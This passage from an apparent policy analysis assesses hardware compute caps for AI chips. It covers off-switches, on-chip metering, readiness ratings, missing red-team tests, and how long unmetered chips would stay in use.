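Petrie's embedded off-switches are mainly meant to stop a $1 billion secret project, which could spend about $31,000 on each of 32,000 chips. The protection could stop that project if bypassing it cost more than this per chip, but a state might be willing to pay that much, so stopping the project would not show that the design could withstand a state.

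The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that a state's top-priority operation has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, as well as infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. The budget is the same as in Petrie's secret project, but the experts' knowledge is years ahead of public knowledge.

That standard is meant to help AI companies protect their models from outsiders, so the owner wants the protections to work. The owner pays for shielded racks, screens employees and lets nobody enter the most sensitive areas alone. A FLOP cap in a hostile state would have none of these safeguards. Its enclosure would have to work in a building where everyone was trying to defeat it and had as long as they needed.

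A cap that eventually failed could still be useful if it delayed the state long enough. If developing a method to defeat the cap took two years and freeing the chips took one more, other governments would have three years to negotiate or prepare. However, they would have to know that the delay was that long. A state could secretly study sample chips while still in the treaty, and announce its departure only when the method was ready.

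### Readiness ratings and missing tests

Ansari's April 2026 ratings show how far the stronger protections are from use. The mechanisms below are the most relevant to a FLOP cap.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection; coarse monitoring of power use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registers; signed statements from existing commercial hardware |
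| Requires R&D | Technically plausible, without a working prototype | On-chip metering; off-switches; flexHEG verification; signed statements that can withstand a state with physical access |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

Inspection and power monitoring are the most mature of these mechanisms, and they can reveal cheating but cannot stop a chip. Ansari considers on-chip metering and off-switches among the mechanisms a treaty would need most, but warns lawmakers not to write rules that assume these two already exist.

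The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, not a survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more conservative assessment. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made unpublished progress in building such protections or defeating them.

As far as public documents show, no red team (a group hired to test a system by attacking it) had published a test of any compute meter by early December 2026. Ansari notes that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG architecture or the embedded off-switch design, or tested either one against physical attacks. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

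*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, is perhaps the closest public work. The researchers had to reconstruct how the proprietary system works, and found that its complexity made it hard to inspect. They tested whether data stays protected as it moves between the main processor and the GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. But they worked within the system's threat model, which excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and they did not test a meter.

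A useful red-team test of a capped chip would measure the cost of defeating the cap, which Petrie and Aarne could not estimate. The testers would need enough chips to find out what share of attempts succeeded, how long each attempt took and how many chips were destroyed. They could publish those figures without revealing the method. The result would set only an upper limit on the cost, because a state's experts might defeat the cap for less.

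### The chips already sold

Even a perfect meter would not affect chips sold without one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that metered hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators, including one to four years to change the leading designs. Manufacturers would keep selling unmetered chips while the designs were being changed. According to Epoch AI's figures, installed NVIDIA computing power grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, the unmetered stock would be 2.3 times its present size after one year and 28 times after four. Petrie and Aarne doubt that such growth can continue past 2030, because it would require a significant share of the world's electricity.

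Once every new chip had a meter, the same growth would help the regulator. Even if nobody retired any old chips, their share of total computing power would fall to 43% after a year, 19% after two and 8% after three. Petrie and Aarne call older chips displaced when they are no longer useful for frontier development, but that is the wrong test for a cap set at a fixed number of operations. A cluster of 32,000 unmetered H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and could still do so in ten years if the chips still worked. If regulators lowered the cap as algorithms improved, the old cluster would become a bigger problem each year.

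New generations of chips can also make an attacker's methods obsolete, because a method that depends on the exact layout of a chip or enclosure may not work on its successor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation remains in frontier use for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. If a state took two of those years to learn how to remove the caps from the older chips, it would have between eight and 23 months of frontier use left. Designers can also correct known faults in each generation. But they often reuse parts of earlier designs, and NiceHash overcame most of NVIDIA's revised mining limiter as well as the original one.

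The time available may also be short because a requirement to put meters in every advanced chip is practical only while few companies make the chips. Ansari estimates that this could remain the case until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. If chipmakers started work in December 2026, the CNAS estimates would put widespread deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even the earliest of those dates would be slightly too late in Ansari's pessimistic scenario.

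Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. No test of a full prototype had been published by December 2026, so that date looks unachievable. The SL5 standard similarly urges AI companies to approach chipmakers during architecture planning, because customers cannot influence a chip's design afterwards.

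A firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips within months, and retrofitted enclosures could follow. The people who hold the chips would have to cooperate with either measure. Companies that want to keep buying hardware might agree, and a state could accept the measures as a condition of a treaty, but smugglers and states outside the treaty would have no reason to cooperate.
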